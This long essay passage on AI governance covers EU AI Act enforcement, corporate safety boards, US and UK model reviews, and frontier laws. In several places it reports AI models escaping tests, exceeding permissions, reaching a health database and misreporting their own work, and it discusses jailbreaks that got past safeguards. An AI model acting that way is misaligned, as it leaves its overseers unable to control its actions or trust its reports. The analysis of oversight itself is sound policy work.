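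Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a fine against any developer of general-purpose models or ordered anyone to change or withdraw such a model.

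Four months is too short to call that a failure. Drug and aviation regulators also ask questions before they punish anyone. But campaigners had urged the Commission to act early, and one told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission also has political reasons for caution. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

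### Does the law cover a model that is still in the laboratory?

The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product's release. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about the law's scope. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly, since developers have that duty regardless of when the model goes on sale.

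That argument should be strongest where the model tested was already on the European market, or was a slightly changed version of one that was. It is weaker for a model that nobody outside the company had used. The exemption made sense when legislators wrote it, because a program under development in 2021 could rarely harm anyone outside the building, and universities did not want to fill in forms before every experiment. It has aged worse than any other part of the Act, because an AI agent with internet access can do damage before its developer has decided whether to sell it.

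The AI Act has many rules about selling a model but far fewer about the experiments that come before the sale, a stage that ethics boards cover in medicine.

Even where the law clearly applies, the Commission may struggle to check what developers tell it. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Indian Express, slightly fewer than the FAA had for supervising Boeing's 1,500 representatives. A panel of 60 independent experts, appointed only in June 2026, supports the unit. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. The 2026 amendments call for "adequate" staff and money for the AI Office, but only in the preamble, which does not bind anyone to a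 number.

### Objections to the Act, and the replies

Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted the law "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The law's risk categories still seem to suit hiring software, because an unfair rejection does the same harm whichever program produced it, though many critics conclude that the categories are obsolete. The categories fit general assistants less well, because their developers don't name one purpose. If a small firm asks an ordinary chatbot to rank its job applicants, it gives the chatbot a high-risk use and can take on the legal duties of a developer, although it has no access to the model and couldn't carry out most of those duties.

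Defenders reply that other parts of the Act cover such cases. Virkkunen called it "clear, risk-based and durable" in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The chapter on models partly supports her. By the time enforcement began, developers of the most advanced models had to address dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control. The summer's incidents involved both, so the categories were well chosen. The problems are the exemption for testing and the small number of people who can carry out checks.

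Critics of the Act's cost can cite the EU itself, which acknowledges in the preamble to the amending law that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected". It attributes this to delays in standards and in national authorities, but gives no figures. The large developers have kept selling in Europe and most have signed the code, so they can evidently bear the cost. Smaller companies have more reason to complain, because when a standard is missing they have to pay a lawyer to predict what it would have contained. The Omnibus gives them some relief, including a simpler form of quality management.

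French President Emmanuel Macron made a broader version of the complaint. If all the leading companies are American or Chinese, he said, Europe may have the best regulations but "we won't be regulating anything". His worry about Europe's industry is reasonable, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because the Act applies to anyone who sells in the EU, and American companies answered the Commission's questions.

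Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the law who left the Commission in 2024, blames the EU's approach, which he says aimed to "pass the law and think about implementation later". The record on standards mostly supports his view. Legislators set a date for the high-risk rules before anyone knew whether companies would have a practical way to meet them.

The best defence of the EU is that it noticed the Act's problems and amended it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus package on 19 November 2025, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the amendments' entry into force to 27 July 2026. The process took 250 days, against 1,198 for the original Act, and finished six days before the high-risk rules would have begun. The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate fake sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The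 Commission had opened an investigation into X in January 2026, after fake sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform.

The EU can write an AI rule in well under a year when it wants to. It probably helped that hardly anyone would defend the images, and that most of the Omnibus postponed or relaxed duties, changes that companies rarely oppose. Tightening the rules on powerful models would meet far more resistance.

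Accounts differ on whether the postponement was political. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) calls the reasons "operational rather than political", since companies would otherwise have faced duties before the specifications were finished. The New York Times article puts more weight on shifting priorities and the fear of falling behind the United States and China.

The Omnibus gave hiring software and similar uses 16 extra months, partly because of poor planning and partly because European governments wanted the delay. The standards were missing, and enforcing the rules in August 2026 would have been chaotic. But the Commission could have put more people on its own specifications instead of waiting for CEN and CENELEC. Late standards also can't explain everything in the Omnibus. Legislators softened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, and moved machinery out of the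 Act's main requirements and under its own safety law. A coalition of governments led by Germany had wanted to do the same for medical devices, toys and lifts.

### China's faster, narrower rules

China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time. On 25 November 2022 its internet regulator issued rules requiring companies to label the output of "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters images, sound, video and text. ChatGPT appeared five days later. *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this as a striking case of a rule that was obsolete almost at once, and notes that even its terminology soon looked strange. China had a second set of rules, for "generative AI", in force by 15 August 2023, and more detailed labelling rules followed in September 2025.

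Neuillé's verdict is too harsh. China's first rules did not anticipate a popular chatbot, but their requirement to label fake videos was as useful after ChatGPT as before it. The rules took effect in January 2023, three and a half years before Europe's equivalent began to apply. China went from its first set of rules to its second in about nine months, which is good for a regulator that had just been surprised.

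A Chinese regulator can issue such rules without a parliamentary vote or much risk that a court will strike them down, so Europe could not simply copy the method. The rules also have other purposes, such as censoring what chatbots say. But Europe could adopt their narrower scope. A regulator could then revise one short rule on labelling without also reopening the law on medical devices and border control, which the negotiators of the Omnibus had to do.

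China acted quickly, but its 2023 rules leave open the gap that troubles the Commission. They apply to services that a company offers to the public in China, so they do not cover a developer that is still testing a model internally.

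## Ethics and safety boards inside AI companies

European and Chinese rules cover little of what a developer does with a model before releasing it. The people most likely to review a model before its release are the developer's employees or people in positions that the developer created. Some companies have appointed ethics boards, others have given special powers to directors or trustees, and the largest developers also have written safety policies that their own staff apply. Unlike universities with their IRBs, AI companies set up most of these bodies voluntarily and decide how much power to give them.

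The power of an AI company's ethics or safety board depends largely on who appoints its members, what they may see, whether they can stop a product, and what happens when they object. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) discusses all four, among other design choices.

### Independence, information and power

A company that picks a board's members can pick people who will agree with it. Schuett and colleagues think a separate committee should often choose the first members, and the board should choose later ones. They also say that nobody should be able to remove members over their decisions. A company that pays a board directly can also threaten to withhold the money. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that it funds several years ahead.

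An outside board is more independent but usually knows less. It depends on public information and whatever the company sends, and the company can leave things out, send them late or bury them in long documents. Employees on an internal board can ask their colleagues, but senior managers can dissolve the board, and members who give unwelcome advice may suffer for it. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards cross-check several sources, such as trusted employees, internal auditors and outside experts.

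A company can promise by contract to obey an outside board, but the worst legal consequence of breaking that promise is liability for breach of contract. In 2023 only Meta's ethics board could make binding decisions, and those decisions concerned content. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta far less than cancelling a product would. Schuett and colleagues expected many companies to resist creating a powerful board. Members of an advisory board can publish their advice or resign if the company ignores them, but that only helps if customers, employees or journalists care.

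| | Who chooses the members | What they see | Can they stop a product or project? | What happened after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's external council (2019) | Google | What Google shares | No | Google closed the council after a week |
| Axon's ethics board (until 2022) | Axon, at first | What Axon shares | No | Nine of 11 members resigned, and Axon suspended the product |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board (2023) | The board itself | What executives report | Yes, in law | The board dismissed the chief executive, who returned five days later |
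| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (2026) | The trustees | Notice of some major company decisions | Only through the directors it elects | No public dispute so far |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | The professors who run it | The whole research proposal | It can advise the funder to refuse | Researchers changed or explained their plans |

### Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI. Google chose all eight members, who were to meet four times a year and publish a report on their discussions. One was the president of the Heritage Foundation, whose views on transgender rights led employees to petition for her removal. Another member resigned on Twitter, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Because the council never reviewed anything, the case is evidence about how companies appoint such boards but doesn't show whether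 their advice is useful.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, did better for a while. Its 11-member board held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. It had not consulted its AI ethics board about the plan, and most members had recently advised against even a limited trial of such drones by police. Nine of the board's 11 members resigned. Axon suspended the project at about the same time, amid wide public criticism, and later set up a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

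The members who resigned got what they wanted, at least for the time being. But they could resign only once, and afterwards Axon was free to design a replacement board as it chose. The board's earlier success was in some ways more impressive because it changed a product without a scandal. But that success depended on Axon's willingness to listen, and by 2022 Axon was no longer willing.

### OpenAI's board

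The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole company in 2023 and had no legal duty to increase profits. In November they dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had lost their confidence. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, put pressure on the board. It also reports that Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

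OpenAI's board had full legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but it depended on employees who could leave. Nearly all of them threatened to move to Microsoft, which would have left the company with almost no staff. The directors also gave the public almost no explanation for the firing, so outsiders who might have supported them had no reason to. The board had not been well informed either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

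The episode is weaker evidence about safety review than people often assume. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety. So nobody knows whether they could have stopped a single dangerous model while leaving him in his job. The staff might have accepted that smaller demand.

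In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments in return for not opposing the reorganisation. The most important commitment is that the foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model.

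This committee has more formal power than any of the advisory boards. But almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they were largely supervising themselves.

### Anthropic's trust

Several former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, also as a public benefit corporation. That form allows directors to consider the public interest but, as Anthropic points out, does not make them answerable to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in its success, to elect some of its directors.

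After Altman's dismissal, investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there, and its general counsel said it could not. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said that the company's trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. At the time, the trust elected one of the five directors and was due to elect three. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had talked to Anthropic as it designed the trust, thought a similar crisis was still possible. The company's answer was reassuring for investors, but it also meant that the trust would have less direct power than the OpenAI board had just used without success.

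According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 changed the balance of control again. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises the amended prospectus, under which the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, however many shares the public buys.

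The trust's majority depends on a director it cannot appoint alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors outright, and the other shareholders, whom the founders can outvote, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh but cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

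Suppose the trustees decide that a new model is too dangerous to release, and the founders disagree. The trustees can replace their three directors with people who share their view, but the three directors elected by shareholders will probably side with the founders. The seventh director, whom the trust cannot replace on its own, then has the deciding vote. If that director sides with the founders, the trust loses four to three.

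Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. This exemption helps the founders. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using it to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the founders, on the committee.

The blogger thezvi, who analyses Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company's founders can overrule its trust if employees support them. Once enough founders have left, the trust will run the company, but he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The choice of directors fits that description. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, who may both be good at supervising a large organisation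 but are not AI researchers.

The arrangement does protect Anthropic from ordinary shareholders. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the company warned investors it might make decisions that conflict with their financial interests. If the founders are more cautious than the market, that protection is valuable, and the trust is mostly a safeguard for after they leave. The trust offers much less protection if the founders are wrong about a model. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold the company to account on safety only up to a point.

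### Stanford's condition on funding

In 2020 a group of Stanford professors created the Ethics and Society Review to cover risks that institutional review boards (IRBs) leave out. An IRB considers risks to the people who take part in a study, but under US rules it should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A new face-recognition method might therefore need no ethics review, even if a police state could use it. The professors persuaded the university's AI institute not to release research grants until applicants had completed the new review. Stanford has published far more about the results of its review than any company has about its own.

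*ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the process. Applicants write a page or more about how their project could harm society, what researchers in their field should do about it, and how their own design follows that advice. The institute first chooses, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors, one from outside the applicant's broad field, then read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. It can ask the applicants to respond, several times if necessary, before it advises the institute, which makes the final decision.

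In early statements, many applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to explain what they would do about the risks they named.

One team planned to build AI tutors and reward the software for keeping students engaged over the long term. The panel pointed out that the software might learn to concentrate on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those at risk of dropping out. The team promised to work with experts on educational equity and to test the tutor on different groups of students. Another team was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. That team agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper it published.

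The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects, and about two-thirds replied. Of these, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to take part again. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, only four people could name a concrete change they had made, two of whom described a significant one. One team was considering rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later, and one researcher found the last round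 of questions "a little bit like busy work".

These results come from researchers' own reports. Nobody had asked about their attitudes before the review, there was no comparison group, and some had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The study shows that a review can make researchers think of new risks without taking much of their time. It is not known whether the finished projects did less harm, and the same is true of research reviewed by IRBs.

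The review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Reviewers or applicants identified possible bias in 80% of the projects and possible deliberate misuse in 61%. In one case, researchers developing software to predict whether chemicals are toxic realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help.

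Unlike the boards at Google and Axon, Stanford's reviewers see every project the institute wants to fund, not just those a manager chooses to show them, and they see it while it is still easy to change. Their power comes from controlling funding that researchers need. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could similarly make new staff positions conditional on review. At a frontier AI developer, computing power would be a better choice, because no large model can be trained without it.

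A company would find this harder to accept than a university did. A Stanford researcher who dislikes the panel's conditions can look for money elsewhere, and losing one grant does not threaten the university. An AI company that denies its main project computing power may lose its lead.

### A pledge that its author could change

The leading AI developers also review their models under published safety policies. These policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the tests and safeguards the company will use. Employees run most of the tests, and senior managers decide whether the results are good enough.

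Anthropic published the first well-known policy of this kind in 2023 and pledged to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

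A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals continue, the world may get the same dangerous technology from less careful people. A company that has privately decided it would not pause should also say so. The new reports at least give outsiders something to examine.

Anthropic's pledge to pause was meant for situations in which pausing would hurt the company commercially. A company with a large lead can wait without falling behind and hardly needs a policy requiring it to, but leading developers are often close together. A drug company can't relax the FDA's standard of proof because a competitor is about to launch a similar drug, whereas Anthropic's board could change the company's policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without the trustees' agreement.

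Anthropic seems to have kept the same position since. thezvi interprets its October 2026 filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model was supposed to carry out complex tasks with little human help. In internal tests, it sometimes exceeded its permissions without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

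NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved in other ways and was less likely to give up when a task became hard. The model also tried to use external tools even when this could create safety risks.

This is the best example so far of internal review stopping a finished product. OpenAI's staff found the faults before any customer used the model, and no regulator had ordered the company to hold it back. OpenAI announced the cancellation at an awkward time, a day before its annual developer conference.

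The circumstances make it hard to say how much credit the review deserves. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that since July, besides the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI model had gained access to an Australian health database, and the company had stopped some training the week before. If GPT-6.1 Astra had caused a similar incident after its release, OpenAI would have had to explain why it ignored its own tests, and regulators, courts and customers would have been less forgiving than a year earlier.

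The faults were also bad for business, because customers do not want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work. Safety and profit therefore both favored shelving the model. A harder case would be a model that pleases its users but helps a few of them harm other people. Shelving the model may also have cost OpenAI fairly little, because it could keep selling the previous one. Within weeks, thezvi was looking ahead to version 6.2.

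OpenAI had held back a model before. In 2019 it released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a smaller version, to see whether people misused it. No scandal had forced it to, which suggests that developers can be cautious without one, although OpenAI had hardly any revenue to lose at the time.

The most plausible explanation is that OpenAI learned of the model's faults from its tests, and the summer's incidents made its managers more willing to act on them. The testing still mattered, because without it the company would have released the model despite the incidents, unaware of the faults. Without the incidents, it might have released the model with a warning and a promise to fix the faults. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have, because the press reports did not name the two safety evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, and OpenAI may have applied a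 stricter standard than it would have a year earlier.

Anthropic's rewrite supports this explanation. The company weakened a safety rule in February, when competition had made the rule a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI enforced one of its own in September, when breaking it would have hurt the company. These are only two cases, from different companies, but both are consistent with internal review following the company's interests.

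### Reputation and inside knowledge

Critics call many of these bodies "ethics washing", meaning that they exist to make a company look responsible. The cases of Google's council and Axon's drones partly support this criticism, as does the experience of people who worked on safety inside the companies. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's safety work, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman accepted that the company had a lot more to do. Schuett and colleagues, who favour ethics boards, acknowledge that a company might appoint celebrities for publicity. They also warn that a board can make things worse if other teams rely on it and check their own work less carefully.

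Defenders reply that insiders know more and can act sooner than outsiders. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision supports them. OpenAI's staff could test an unreleased model and cancel it before launch, whereas the European Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. To do the same, an outside body would need access to the model, the computing power to run it and people who understood the results. Schuett and colleagues make the more modest and more defensible claim that a board adds a layer of defence alongside other checks.

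The critics are right that the motive is to avoid embarrassment, but they conclude too much from it, because that motive can lead people to do useful work. One Stanford engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad uses for their technology, because they didn't want the panel to notice something obvious they had missed. In the same survey, 73% of researchers thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely.

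But concern for reputation influences people's conduct only when others can find out about it. The Stanford engineer expected a panel of professors to read the statement. Engineers at Boeing who noticed the faults in MCAS had no such audience, and their knowledge did little good. An AI company's reviewers are in a similar position if managers can overrule them in private.

A company that wanted its board to have influence could fairly easily set the pass mark for each safety test before running it, publish the results for models it shelves as well as those it releases, and tell the public whenever managers reject the board's advice. Schuett and colleagues also suggest making the board a contact point for whistleblowers, so that an engineer who finds a serious flaw can go to someone other than the manager who wants to release the model. These measures would not let the board stop a product,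 but managers who overruled it would have to defend their decision in public before the product had hurt anyone.

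## Government review of frontier AI models in the United States and Britain

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without an order from any government. Three months earlier, the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale. No American law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but for a few weeks that summer the country had something close to such a requirement.

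### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available to far fewer customers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no practical way to separate these people from its other users immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

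The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology such as advanced chips out of other countries. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July but had never explained them.

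OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, according to the Cato Institute. The company later "got clearance" to release the model, according to *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

Officials had tried a softer approach in the spring, when they asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to an earlier version of Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* gives two apparent reasons: officials feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second reason concerns the government's own supply as a customer rather than safety. Anthropic could in theory have refused. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly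 improvised licensing regime".

### What the June order set up

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the suspension. He had postponed signing it in May over concerns about American competitiveness, and the final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

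The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes a voluntary review procedure. A developer finishing a model that may be good at hacking can ask the National Security Agency (NSA) to test it on a classified benchmark. If the model scores above a threshold, the NSA's director designates it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". These might include a bank or an electricity company, which could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have the same tool.

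The benchmark determines which models the government wants to examine. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in some other way might never qualify. The order sets no standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, and it states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing. Keeping the benchmark secret is defensible, because a developer could train a model to do well or badly on a published test, but the government could still explain what it will do with the results.

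Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order is voluntary in form but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. Little of that system can have existed on 12 June, since agencies had 60 days to design it. The government suspended Anthropic's models under a different power.

### Was the suspension justified?

The government cited national security. Officials had reportedly found jailbreaks, or ways to bypass the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). A narrow jailbreak works for particular requests, while a universal one unlocks a wide range of help the model would otherwise refuse.

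Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. In a demonstration the company reviewed, the technique revealed a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

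Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and it may not have seen all the evidence. The request it describes is also hard to police, because a programmer fixing her own software and a thief trying to break into it could type the same words. But if such a jailbreak is enough to suspend a model, few models could stay on sale.

The best argument for the government's position is that somebody who finds a serious jailbreak can post it online and thousands of people can use it the same day, while officials might need weeks to establish how dangerous it is. The FAA waited for better information after the first 737 MAX crash, and a second aircraft crashed. It was reasonable for the government to want the power to suspend first and investigate afterwards.

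However, officials chose a power that was poorly suited to the danger. The order barred foreign engineers who worked at Anthropic but not American criminals, for whom a jailbreak works just as well. An emergency can excuse officials for giving no reasons on the first afternoon, but not after they have lifted the restriction.

The Cato Institute argues that this was worse than an FDA for AI, which it also opposes. A formal regulator has to follow a statute, give reasons and allow appeals. In June, nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous to sell, or what then made them safe enough. Fable came back with tighter safeguards that passed requests to weaker models more often. The government may therefore have gained something, but no one has published evidence that the change dealt with the original concern.

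Cato also warns that companies that refuse the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The June episode is poor evidence for that, since Anthropic had let the government test its safeguards. It suggests instead that cooperating gives developers no protection, which is almost more discouraging for them. Still, it is understandable to suspect a political motive, because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

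The lack of explanation was probably legal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary duties to invite public comment and from the usual form of court review. The law professors Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman use the term "presidential regulation" for governing through such powers, which a president can direct without normal rule-making. These powers avoid the delays that critics of American rule-making complain about, but they also leave outsiders unable to judge a decision. Without the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was a correct rejection or a false one.

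Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Cato also wants Congress to write a statute, but would almost certainly prefer a much narrower one.

### How well would an FDA for AI work?

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the FDA's deadlines, and Carson Ezell argue that simply copying the drug system would work badly for frontier models because AI differs from drugs in several ways.

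An AI product is harder to define than a drug. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, and changing the molecule makes it a new drug. An AI product consists of a trained model and its instructions, safeguards and tools, any of which the developer can change overnight. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were the same model with different safeguards. A regulator would have to decide whether to license the underlying model, each finished product, or both. The developer could later weaken the safeguards if the regulator licensed only the model, but licensing every change would require constant reviews. The FDA's predetermined change plans for medical software offer a partial solution, but they work only when a company can describe its changes in advance.

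Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about harm. Drug regulators can estimate how often a side effect will occur by giving the drug to more patients. No similar method can estimate the chance that a model will help someone black out a city, because there is no series of comparable events to count. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risks with known odds.

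Even where testers can count failures, rare ones are hard to rule out. A safeguard that fails on average once in every 1,000 attempts to get round it has about a 37% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure. Over ten million attempts, it would fail about 10,000 times. Attackers also keep trying variations on whatever nearly worked, rather than choosing their requests at random.

A harmful drug mainly affects the patients who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it, whereas a copied jailbreak or a stolen AI model can harm people who never used the product, and no regulator can recall the copies. This strengthens the case for review before release, because acting afterwards may be too late. But it also limits what one country's approval can achieve. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) considers it broadly feasible to regulate AI applications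 within a country, but argues that structural constraints weaken the traditional methods of regulating development at the global frontier. A foreign developer that never sells in the United States has no reason to apply for an American licence.

The objections are weaker against phased review. A developer could give a model first to government testers, then to a few hundred trusted organisations, and finally to the public, and could stop at any stage, as in drug trials. The June order encourages roughly this sequence for models with strong hacking skills. Starting with optional review would let officials find out which tests predict trouble before a company's right to sell depends on them. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments should learn from experiments and from other kinds of AI regulation.

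This is a persuasive argument against opening a full licensing agency right away, but a weaker one for leaving the government with no power to stop a release in the meantime. The events of June showed that a president who lacks such a power may improvise one.

### Testing by invitation in Britain

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the government but is not a regulator. Developers give it access to models, often before release, and its staff test whether the models can help with tasks such as hacking or making biological weapons. Staff also try to break the models' safeguards. The institute reports its findings to the developer but does not certify any model as safe.

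In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Finding them was becoming harder, however. The time an expert needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. The best models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

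Developers have used such findings. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. It also said that CAISI, the American testing centre, had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer that OpenAI's agent was using, and that OpenAI fixed the fault within one business day.

Voluntary testing therefore catches real defects before release, a stage the EU's AI Act covers poorly. It may also work better because it is voluntary. A company is more likely to hand over an unfinished model and describe its weak points to people who can't fine it for them, an arrangement Boeing's engineers never had with the FAA.

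But the institute depends on developers to submit their models voluntarily. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it before release, and no British law required the company to do so. Developers have more reason to skip the tests if they are in a hurry, and still more if they have something to hide. Even those that submit a model do not have to wait for the results or act on them. The institute's record is best read as evidence about the models that cooperating companies chose to share.

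### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) assesses the four methods that Americans propose most often for regulating AI. Disclosure requires a company to publish information, registration to tell the government that it or its product exists, licensing to get permission, and auditing to have someone else check it. Guha and colleagues doubt that any of these is as easy as its supporters think, because each needs a clear aim, an agency able to enforce it and technical standards that mostly do not exist. They also warn that a method may not fit the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, licensing the developers of the largest models would not stop a small firm from writing an unfair résumé-scoring program.

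American states have now adopted three of the methods for frontier models, but not licensing. California, New York and Illinois apply their main laws to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. Illinois places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California SB 53 | California SB 813 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
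|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | 2026 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
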